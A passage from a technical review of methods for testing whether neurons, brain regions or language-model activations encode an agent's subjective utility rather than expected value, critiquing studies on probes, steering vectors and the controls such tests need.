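None of the three clusters matches either monkey's valuation of both lotteries, but the network built from them comes closer. Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz, in *Reliable population signal of subjective economic value from unreliable neurons*, found a sharper contrast in the orbitofrontal cortex, where individual neurons processed amount and probability in varied and unreliable ways but their averaged signals matched the animals' choices well.

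Averaging can produce such a match in two ways. If every neuron carries the agent's SU plus noise, averaging removes the noise and reveals the shared curve. But neurons with quite different curves can also average to something close to the agent's. Suppose half of the neurons respond to payoffs with an exponent of 0.4 and half with 1.6, where payoffs are expressed as fractions of the largest. For half the largest payoff, the two groups give 0.758 and 0.330, which average to 0.544, while an agent with α = 0.88 gives 0.543. For a tenth of the largest payoff, the agreement is poor, since the neurons average 0.21 and the agent gives 0.13, but an experiment with few small payoffs would miss this.

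In this second case, no unit represents the agent's valuation, but the population might still do so if later stages of the brain or network use the average. However, the weights in that average are often free. By weighting the two groups differently, a researcher could match the half-payoff value of any agent with an α between 0.4 and 1.6. Imaizumi and colleagues avoided this by fixing the weights at plus or minus one, whereas training a probe fits thousands of weights.

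A stricter test would check whether an agent's activity matches its own choices better than another agent's choices. Imaizumi and colleagues pooled the neurons of both monkeys, so their network can't be used for this test, and two animals would be a small sample anyway.

The firing model also assumes that a neuron's rate is a linear function of SU. *A Neural Population Code for Value in Human Orbitofrontal Cortex* questions this assumption because individual neurons can correlate either positively or negatively with subjective value, which is hard to reconcile with a single linear code. Negative gains account for negative correlations, but not for a curved response. If a neuron's rate follows SU^c, the fit multiplies both α and δ by c. A difference in α between neurons and choices may therefore only mean that firing is a curved function of value. Certainty equivalents don't change, so they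 are safer to compare.

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* uses a related measure that needs no utility function. One option varied in probability while the other stayed fixed. The study estimated the probability at which a neuron responded equally to both options, and compared it with the probability at which the monkey chose both equally often. The neurons in this analysis were not preselected for coding subjective value, which makes a match between the two probabilities more informative. The point of equality is the same for any response that rises steadily with value, provided that the estimate allows for the response's shape.

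### Too few amounts to fit a curve

Direct fitting needs a wide range of payoffs and probabilities, which many experiments lack. In *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory* (Yang, Li and Stuphorn, 2022), two monkeys gambled for tokens. Six tokens earned a drink of water, and leftover tokens carried over to the next trial. Some gambles won three tokens or nothing, and others lost three tokens or nothing. The better outcome had a 10%, 50% or 75% chance. The alternative to gambling was a sure gain or loss of up to three tokens.

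The monkeys' choices changed with their wealth. Yang and colleagues fitted prospect theory separately for each number of tokens a monkey held at the start of a trial. As that number rose from zero to five, α fell from 1.63 to 0.79 in one monkey and from 1.58 to 0.97 in the other, so both became less willing to gamble for gains.

They recorded 240 neurons in the anterior insula, a region that earlier work had linked to risk, and analysed trials that offered only one option. For each neuron, they fitted 163 linear regressions with different combinations of variables for tokens, value and risk, and kept the one with the best AIC. They didn't fit α or γ to the neural activity. By this method, 149 neurons encoded at least one variable. The number of tokens already owned was the most common (105 neurons), followed by some form of value (73) and risk (19).

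Those counts may include many false positives. The regressions drew on 15 token, value and risk variables, and Yang and colleagues counted a neuron if any variable in its best model was significant at the 5% level. If the variables were independent, a neuron that encoded none of them would have about a 54% chance of at least one significant result. The variables overlap, so the true false-positive rate is lower, but false positives could still account for a good part of the 62% of neurons that qualified.

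Fourteen neurons followed value across both gains and losses, but the data couldn't show whether they carried EV or SU. The researchers say the small number of amounts and probabilities made it very difficult to test for curved utility or weighting in either the choices or the neurons, so they looked for broader features of prospect theory instead. The average standardized slope was steeper for neurons that tracked losses (2.97) than for neurons that tracked gains (2.05), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

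Comparing the curves across levels of wealth is a better test, because the gambles stay the same while the fitted curves change. When the monkeys owned more tokens, the slope of the loss neurons fell from 3.49 to 2.47 (p = 0.017), in line with the flatter utility curves fitted to their choices. The slope of the gain neurons fell only from 2.38 to 2.06 (p = 0.29). However, the neurons might respond less to any cue when a reward is near, which would flatten their slopes even if the monkeys valued tokens the same way as before.

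### Comparing theories on the brain signal

A middle course is to keep the parameters from choices but let the neural data decide between theories. Williams, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Testing models at the neural level*, did this with fMRI. Their 27 participants each made 180 choices between lotteries with two outcomes, paying between 0 and 50 points. The researchers took the lotteries from earlier studies and selected pairs that would separate three theories:

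- Expected utility uses a power utility and the stated probabilities.
- Prospect theory adds a two-parameter weighting function.
- The mean-variance-skewness model adds up three statistics of a lottery, each with its own weight: its EV, the spread of its payoffs, and how lopsided that spread is.

Even with these lotteries, the theories made similar predictions. Prospect theory correctly predicted 74% of the choices, mean-variance-skewness 72% and expected utility 68%. The first two predicted the same choice in 87% of trials. The lottery values calculated under the three theories had pairwise rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.97.

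Williams and colleagues computed each person's values under each of three theories, converted them to certainty equivalents, and found the brain regions where activity followed the values under all three. They then compared how well each theory explained the signal in those regions. They report each theory's exceedance probability, which is the probability that it is the best description for more people than either of the other two.

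| Data | Best theory | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Prospect theory | 0.99 |
| Striatum | Prospect theory | 1.00 |
| Intraparietal cortex | Prospect theory | 0.98 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Mean-variance-skewness | 0.96 |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Mean-variance-skewness | 0.96 |
| Insula | Undecided | – |

The ventromedial result concerns the difference in value between the two lotteries at the moment of choice, and the other brain results concern the sum of their values. The usual practice is to compare the brain data only with the theory that best fits the choices. If the researchers had done that, they would have concluded that activity in all these regions follows prospect theory.

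The frontal results are less secure than the probabilities suggest, because Williams and colleagues fixed choice sensitivity (φ) at 1 for all three theories. This hardly constrains the mean-variance-skewness model, since multiplying its three weights by the same number has the same effect as changing φ. Expected utility and prospect theory can't be rescaled this way, so noise in a person's choices distorts their fitted curves, as in the earlier example where a risk-neutral but noisy agent got an α of 0.21. This distorts the values computed from the curves, and a region might fit mean-variance-skewness better only because that model's values contain less of this error.

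The comparison also leaves out plain EV, so it would assign a region that carried EV to whichever theory's fitted values were closest to EV. As the researchers say, an exceedance probability only ranks the theories in the set and can't show that the top-ranked one generated the data.

### Profiling a network unit over a grid

In an artificial network, the researcher can run direct fits for every unit without a non-linear search. For any fixed α and γ, SU is just a list of numbers, and the best gain and baseline come from an ordinary regression. The procedure for a language model would be:

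1. Choose a grid, for example α from 0.2 to 2 and γ from 0.3 to 2, both in steps of 0.05. This makes 1,295 pairs, including α = γ = 1, which is EV.
2. For each pair, compute SU for all the gambles.
3. Regress each unit's activation on that SU over the training gambles.
4. Use the result to predict the activations for held-out gambles, and record the error.
5. Plot the error over the grid, and mark EV and the region of α and γ that is compatible with the model's choices.

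The grid of fits is called a profile because each point shows the fit with the best gain and baseline for that point. Plotting the whole grid shows ridges, where several pairs of α and γ fit about equally well, whereas a search would return only one of them. If the noise is independent and roughly normal, the researcher can draw a confidence region by computing the log-likelihood over all the gambles and keeping the pairs within 3.0 of the maximum. The held-out error is better for judging whether the curves improve on EV. Adding δ as a third dimension multiplies the computation but lets the researcher compare certainty equivalents.

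If the confidence region from neural activity overlaps the one from choices and excludes EV, the result supports the claim that the unit encodes the agent's own valuation. A region around EV suggests that the unit encodes EV, and a region elsewhere suggests that the unit follows a different curve from the agent's. A regressor built from the parameters fitted to choices would usually hide this last case, because a unit with α = 0.5 still correlates strongly with SU computed from α = 0.88.

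However, direct fitting doesn't solve the problem of overlap between SU and EV. In the earlier example, where a unit carries SU with α = 0.88 and w(p) = p, excluding α = 1 still takes about 11,300 gambles. With 1,000 gambles, the standard error of the unit's α is about 0.14, and larger if γ is also free. An estimate of 0.8 would be consistent with the choices, but nearly as consistent with EV.

With thousands of units, some will match the behavioural estimates by chance. If the researcher selects the units whose α and γ are closest to the agent's, the match is not evidence, because the selection produced it. The researcher can instead select units by how well a flexible function of payoff and probability predicts their activations, then report the distribution of α and γ in those units on new gambles. Williams and colleagues avoided this kind of bias by choosing regions where all three theories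 fitted.

Probe directions need even more care, because a probe trained to predict SU with α = 0.88 will give an output whose profile peaks near 0.88, regardless of what the units encode. Training a separate probe for each point on the grid doesn't solve this, because a weighted sum of many units can produce many different curves, as in the pooling example. The probe has to be trained on labels that don't depend on α or γ. One possibility is to use pairs in which one gamble has a higher payoff and the same probability, or a higher probability and the same payoff. Every agent with increasing curves prefers that gamble, so the labels contain no information about curvature. The researcher can then profile the probe's output on other gambles.

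Even a well-determined curve may be unrelated to value. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave language models numbers from 1 to 1,000 in plain sentences that didn't involve a gamble, and measured the distances between the activations. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in the logarithm of the numbers explained 83–88% of the variation in distance at the best layers, compared with 14–32% for ordinary differences. The logarithmic spacing also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and for durations and lengths.

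A unit with this spacing would respond less to each additional dollar, so its fitted α would be well below 1 even in a language model that always chooses the option with the higher EV. In a risk-averse language model, the unit's α could match the α fitted to the model's choices by coincidence. The simplest control is to refit α on prompts that mention the same amounts without offering them, such as "The invoice is for $50." If α is the same, it probably describes how the network represents numbers.

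Another check is to change the language model's attitude to risk, by one of the methods described earlier, and repeat the profile. The spacing of numbers should stay roughly the same, while a curve that reflects the agent's valuation should change with the parameters fitted to its choices.

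## Fitted utilities in language-model activations

Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits utility and weighting curves to a language model's choices and then tests SU against EV in the same model's activations. The closest studies summarize preferences in other ways, such as by mapping the gambles a model favors or assigning a separate utility to each of several thousand tasks.

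### A map of preferences over three payoffs

The map comes from the chain of 3,000 questions that Zhu and colleagues put to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the three probabilities varied. Each question after the first paired the gamble Gemma had just chosen with a new one, whose probabilities were drawn uniformly from all possible combinations. Gambles that Gemma preferred stayed in the chain longer, so the density of the chosen gambles reflects its preferences.

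The activations came from a separate prompt that described one gamble and asked for one word on how appealing it was. Zhu and colleagues predicted each gamble's density from its activations with Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many of the weights to zero. They don't report a test of this regression on held-out gambles or any comparison with EV. They wanted a direction for steering Gemma, and it can be useful for that whether it encodes SU or EV.

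How far SU and EV overlap on these gambles is easy to work out. Let a be the probability of $50 and b the probability of $100, and measure payoffs in units of $100. If w(p) = p and c stands for u(50)/u(100), then

EV = 0.5a + b and SU = ca + b.

With probabilities drawn evenly, a and b each have a variance of 1/18, and their covariance is −1/36. It follows that

Var(EV) = 0.75/18

Var(SU) = (c² − c + 1)/18

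Cov(EV, SU) = 0.75/18.

At c = 0.7 the correlation is √(0.75/0.79), or 0.974. An agent with this c is very risk-averse, with an α of 0.51, and values a 50% chance of $100 at only $26. At α = 0.88 the correlation is 0.999, and under the earlier assumptions a test would need about 12,500 gambles to separate SU from EV. Even the most extreme utilities, which make $50 worth nothing or as much as $100, lower the correlation only to 0.87.

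There is a worse problem, which more gambles can't solve. Because the covariance equals the variance of EV, the EV-orthogonal remainder is simply SU − EV with its average removed:

remainder = (c − 0.5)(a − 1/3).

This is a multiple of a, the chance of $50, which is printed in the prompt. A unit that responds to that number would look exactly like a unit that carries SU. The remainder also has the same shape for every agent with w(p) = p, however risk-averse the agent is. A test for SU therefore has to vary the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

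In the method that Zhu and colleagues used, the chance of choosing a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z is π(z′)/(π(z) + π(z′)), where π is the density. The logistic choice rule has this form if π is proportional to exp(φ·SU), so the regression's target, the density map, is an exponential function of SU. For an agent that follows EV exactly, with φ = 5 per $100, the density correlates only 0.86 with EV. A researcher could mistake the nonlinear relation for curved utility, but taking the logarithm of the density would remove it.

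Zhu and colleagues also compared the map with the predictions of expected utility and of prospect theory (α = 0.88, γ = 0.52) and found that it resembled neither. The comparison is reasonable because the exponential doesn't affect the shape of the contour lines. But a chain of 3,000 choices gives a noisy map, and they used standard examples of the two theories instead of fitting the curves to Gemma's choices.

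### Steering towards risk

Zhu and colleagues used the regression weights as a steering vector, which they added to Gemma's activations at every token. For a second vector, they asked Gemma for the most it would pay for each gamble and repeated the regression with these certainty equivalents. A third, contrastive vector was the average difference between activations for words such as "danger" and words such as "safety". They scaled all three to the same length and tested them on four choices, such as one between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000.

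The contrastive vector had little effect on these choices, while the other two vectors made Gemma more willing to gamble when added and less willing when subtracted. So the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just its length. But this doesn't favor SU over EV, since neither the density nor the certainty equivalents have been separated from EV.

If anything, the result is odd for a vector that carries value. Suppose it raises the value of whatever gamble the tokens describe by s. Adding it at every token raises both options, and the choice rule gives

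φ[(SU_A + s) − (SU_B + s)] = φ(SU_A − SU_B),

so the choice shouldn't change. The vector may instead carry something like a willingness to take risks, or it may act on the answer. Its largest effect was at layer 39 of 42, close to the output, and in the paper's example prompt the risky gamble is option A. If Zhu and colleagues kept that order throughout, a vector that simply favored the letter "A" would produce the same result.

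A second experiment makes it less likely that the letter explanation fully accounts for the effect. Steering also changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 activities are, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, on a scale from 1 to 7. The vector from the density map changed these ratings most effectively at layer 8. But each layer had its own vector, so we can't infer from this result what the vector at layer 39 represents.

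The vectors from the two measures of preference also differed in the early layers. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. Both measures describe the same gambles and the regressions used the same activations, so if the regressions had recovered the same representation of value, the vectors should have been similar at any layer that contained it.

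In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen looked for risk attitudes directly in the models' activations. They prompted the models to give risk-averse and risk-seeking answers, then trained a sparse linear probe to tell the two apart. The resulting "risk axis" ordered the models' lottery choices. Pushing activations towards risk seeking also made the models more patient, lowering the discount rate implied by their choices between earlier and later rewards, but had only a weak effect on how selfishly they divided money.

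An axis of this kind differs from SU, which varies between gambles for one agent. An attitude to risk varies between agents, or between prompts, for the same gamble. In the notation of the choice model, the axis is closer to α than to w(p)·x^α. A network could represent both, either or neither, and there is no reason to expect a probe trained on prompts that encourage or discourage risk to find SU.

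Steering a model along a direction that predicts its risky behaviour does not always change that behaviour. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had language models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a $10 bet lost $1 on average. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they predicted measures of risky betting from activations and tested the predictions on held-out games. They first removed the effects of the current balance and the number of rounds played, which a probe could have used as a shortcut.

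Risky betting could be predicted from the activations, but adding the predictive direction to them didn't change the size of the bets. Bet size did change when the added direction was the average activation in high-bet rounds minus the average in low-bet rounds, and this effect was clearer in Gemma. The weights that predicted bankruptcy were nearly unrelated from one game to another, so they can't be a general measure of how risky a gamble is.

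### Utilities with no curve behind them

Other studies fit a separate utility for each item instead of the two curves. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to physicists discovering a new particle. Each language model chose between pairs of outcomes, answering ten times for each order of the pair. The researchers gave every outcome a normal distribution of utility and found the means and variances that best predicted the choices. They then trained linear probes to predict these means and variances from the model's hidden states.

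The probe's utilities predicted choices little better than chance for Llama-3.2-1B, but almost as well as the free utilities for Llama-3.3-70B. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models contain representations of utility.

Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. The reported accuracy comes from the layer that did best on the test set, which favors the probe somewhat. Also, a state in the 70B model has 8,192 numbers, many more than there are outcomes. If the test used new pairs of the same outcomes, the probe could have memorized a utility for each outcome and still predicted the new pairs well. Part of the improvement with model size may also arise because larger models have more consistent preferences, which are easier for any probe to predict.

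The study also includes lotteries, and finds that the utilities larger models assign to them are closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. Lotteries would be a natural way to test SU against EV, but the probes used only the individual outcomes, which have no probabilities.

Gilg and colleagues used the same approach on 6,000 tasks, such as writing a story or solving a mathematics problem, but split the data much better. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to choose how strongly to penalize large weights, and tested it on the last 1,000, using the independent run mentioned earlier. They also chose the layer and token position on held-out data, so the reported scores should contain little of the selection effect described earlier.

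| Language model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The results in the second column come from leaving out each of 14 topics in turn. The test pool has 1,000 tasks according to the main text and 4,000 according to the appendix, but even with 1,000 the standard error for Gemma would be only 0.008.

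Each of these utilities is a single number fitted for one task, and no formula gives the value for a new task, so they are not SU. The tasks have no payoffs or probabilities, so there is no α or γ to estimate and no EV to compare the utilities with. A high correlation shows that activations predict what the language model prefers, but not how the preference depends on payoffs or probabilities.

If the model likes mathematics and dislikes advertising copy, a probe can predict its choices well just by recognizing the topic of a task. To measure how well content alone predicts choices, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The probes on both language models did better than this baseline, and the advantage grew on new topics.

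In a stronger test, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed the preferences by prompting Gemma to adopt different personas, and they fitted new utilities for each. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the default assistant. A probe that had learned only which tasks the assistant prefers should therefore have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. But when the probe trained on the assistant was applied to activations recorded under the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with that persona's utilities. For every persona tested, the probe's predictions correlated better with the persona's utilities than the assistant's own utilities did.

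The probes transfer only partly across personas. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for 6% of the variance, and the probes were biased towards the persona that supplied their training data. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared" across personas, but in the current one they claim only that some information transfers. Almost nothing transferred between the default assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic.

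Smaller changes to the prompt worked better. In one test, the prompt described a character in ten sentences, and only the sentence about the character's interests changed. Among 50 tasks, the one matching the new sentence had the largest increase in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma. A text encoder might also detect the new sentence, but a probe that used only the task text couldn't produce this result.

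Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma more precisely than Zhu and colleagues did. They added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, which should change the choice if the direction carries value. The chance of choosing the favored task went from about 1% to 99% across the range of steering strengths, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. They used 50 pairs of tasks to pick the layer and 150 to measure the effect, though the two sets shared two pairs and some other tasks.

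None of the steering methods tried on Qwen had a similar effect, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction controls choices. Several probes at right angles to one another also predicted preferences in the same set of tasks, so more than one direction can predict them.

### Values from a model of learning

The closest precedent for the two-stage design itself is a study of learning from rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple text-based game. In each episode the model made two choices, and the second led to a number of points. It played 100 separate games of 30 episodes each and usually improved.

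Q-learning stores a value for each action in each situation. It updates these values with a temporal-difference error, a reward prediction error that also counts the discounted value of the next situation. When used to model Llama's choices, Q-learning had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for a version that considered only immediate rewards. Lower is better, so including future value improved the prediction.

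Demircan and colleagues searched the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. The best match was a feature in block 34 of 80, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Selecting the best of many features can't explain a correlation that high. With a few dozen active features per block, there were perhaps 3,000 candidates. Even if each of the 100 games counted as just one observation, the highest correlation among 3,000 unrelated features would average only about 0.35.

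Demircan and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.1 and the discount to 0.99, and averaged the error over the last four steps because this gave a good fit to both the behaviour and the activations. Choosing a regressor partly because it fits the activations is a mild form of the circularity described earlier.

The comparison with rival quantities was better here than in most of the studies of value. In a task with no rewards, Llama read a sequence of words that followed a hidden network of connections. The features had a maximum correlation of 0.60 with the temporal-difference error of a learner that predicts future visits, and of 0.18 with the surprise of a learner that only counts transitions. A similar comparison between SU and EV would be much closer, because the two are so alike.

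They then removed features to see whether Llama used them. Setting the feature in block 34 to zero made Llama score fewer points and choose less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block had neither effect. In the task with the hidden network, removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy in predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9%, out of a possible 25%.

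This is good evidence that the features matter for the task, but weaker evidence that they matter because they encode the error, since a feature with almost no correlation with the error may also be rarely active. A fairer comparison would be to remove a control feature that is equally active and tracks the reward or the position in the game.

### Finding a suitable language model

Nobody seems to have run the full test, perhaps partly because few open-weight models depart from EV and still choose consistently, as described earlier. Among the open-weight models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Llama-3.1-70B took the gamble on 73.0% of trials when the gamble had the higher EV and on 21.2% when it had the lower. Llama-4-Maverick did so on 31.9% and 22.8%, and none of the choice models fitted it well. Wang, Lin and colleagues fitted seven language models, and the two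 that failed their checks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, both have open weights. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, four-parameter fits predicted the leading conversational models considerably less well than the reasoning models, which are closest to EV.

A researcher could instead make a suitable agent by fine-tuning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investments, described each model's risk aversion with one parameter, and found that all twelve were risk-averse. They then fine-tuned an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

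Their prompts gave each investment's expected return and standard deviation, so the language model could read EV from the text. For the test described here, the researcher would have to fine-tune the model on gambles with payoffs and probabilities. Fine-tuning would provide known true curves and several agents that share almost the same network, but it might create a representation of SU that ordinary language models don't have. A positive result would therefore show that the method can detect SU, but the researcher would still need to look for it in a model without this training.

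### Controls for the missing test

Even if SU predicts a unit's activations, or a probe predicts SU, on gambles held out from every fit, several explanations other than valuation remain, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| EV in the same regression | The activations carry EV, which overlaps with SU |
| Free functions of payoff and of probability | The activations carry the two numbers separately |
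| SU from another agent's parameters | Any plausible pair of curves would fit as well |
| Text encoder | Any good representation of the text would predict SU |
| Untrained network | A large probe can build SU from arbitrary features of the prompt |
| Intervention | The network carries SU but doesn't use it to choose |

**EV, payoff and probability.** Linear terms for p and x are too weak a control, because networks often represent amounts on a compressed scale. It is safer to include EV and give every payoff level and every probability level its own coefficient. For the uniform single-payoff gambles used earlier, with w(p) = p, this leaves a quarter as much variation in SU as the linear terms do. At α = 0.5, the number of gambles needed rises from about 2,400 to 9,400, but the remaining variation can only come from combining payoff and probability in a way that differs from EV.

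The same control matters when a researcher compares probes. Over these gambles, a sum of one function of p and one function of x can predict 86% of the variance in EV and 92% of the variance in SU at α = 0.5. So if the activations encoded payoff and probability separately but not their product, the probe for SU would score higher than the probe for EV. A researcher who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the network encodes SU rather than EV.

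**Another agent's parameters.** The researcher computes a second regressor from curves fitted to a different language model and checks whether it explains the activations less well. If the two agents have α = 0.6 and α = 0.8, both with w(p) = p, their remainders have almost the same shape, so their regressors would do equally well once EV is included. An agent that distorts probabilities but has no utility curvature is a better comparison. For agents close to EV, its remainder has a correlation of −0.38 with that of an agent that has only utility curvature below 1. The grid profile described earlier extends the comparison to every pair of curves.

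This control is needed because human-like curves can appear in a network that has no preferences about gambles. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small network, Arithmetic-GPT, only on a million equations of the kind used to calculate EV. In the version whose numbers followed everyday frequencies, they reduced the network's representation of each number to one dimension and fitted utility and probability-weighting curves to the results. The utility exponent for gains was 0.42 and the weighting parameter was 0.58, both within or close to the range for people. A match between activations and a typical human α is therefore weak evidence of valuation, but a match to this agent's parameters and not to another's would be much harder to explain this way.

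Fine-tuned copies make the comparison stricter. If one copy has α = 0.6 and another has α = 1.4, their remainders have opposite signs, and each copy's activations should follow its own remainder. Inducing fear, as described earlier, offers a similar contrast but changes the prompt instead of the weights.

For described gambles, SU is a function of numbers in the text, so a text encoder that has never made a choice may predict it. A probe on the language model may beat one on the encoder simply because the language model is better at multiplication. To check this, the researcher should train both probes on EV as well. If the language model's advantage is large for EV but disappears for the part of SU orthogonal to EV, better arithmetic is the likely explanation.

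The encoder is most useful when preferences change and the text doesn't. When two fine-tuned copies receive the same prompts, the encoder's output is identical for both, so it can't explain any difference between them. Prompted personas do change the text, so Gilg and colleagues had to check how this affected the encoder's output. Under the default assistant, their probe on Gemma scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. Under the evil persona, the probe's order reversed when they read the activations after a prepared answer, but the encoder still ranked the harmless tasks higher. The reversal didn't occur on Qwen, or on Gemma when they read the activations before the answer.

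An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, still receives the prompt, and its thousands of activations still differ from one gamble to the next. If each payoff and each probability is a single token, a probe may be able to give each of them its own weight, which is enough to reach the 92% above. Zhu and colleagues used the final layer of Arithmetic-GPT to predict people's choices in about 13,000 problems. The trained network explained 70.8% of the variance and an untrained copy 21.0%, compared with 31.6% for the difference in EV and 51.5% for prospect theory. These figures concern people's choices and not the network's own, but they show why a probe's score shouldn't be compared with a baseline of zero.

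Comparing against an untrained network rules out only explanations that depend on the architecture and the size of the probe. A trained network that represents numbers well but has no preferences would still pass, so this control can't replace the ones above.

**Intervention.** If a direction encodes SU at the tokens that describe a gamble, the choice rule predicts how much steering along it will change the choice. Steering either gamble by the equivalent of s units of SU should change the log-odds of choosing that gamble by φs. With φ = 0.5 and s = 4, the log-odds rise by 2, so a gamble chosen 50% of the time would be chosen 88% of the time. A direction that only favors one answer letter would fail this test when the options swap places, because its effect would stay with the letter instead of following the gamble.

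Steering of this kind can't distinguish SU from EV, since directions for two quantities that correlate at 0.99 will be nearly the same, and moving along either should change the choice. A more specific intervention would adjust the activation for each gamble separately, subtracting the part that corresponds to that gamble's EV-orthogonal remainder so that the position along the direction depends only on EV. The researcher would then collect new choices and refit the curves.

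For example, an agent with α = 0.6 and w(p) = p values a 50% chance of $100 at $31.50. If the agent uses the direction to choose, the adjustment should bring this value close to $50 and leave φ roughly the same. If the adjustment only damages the network, φ should fall while the value stays near $31.50. Shuffling the adjustments among the gambles is a control of exactly the same size, and should make the choices noisier without moving them towards EV.
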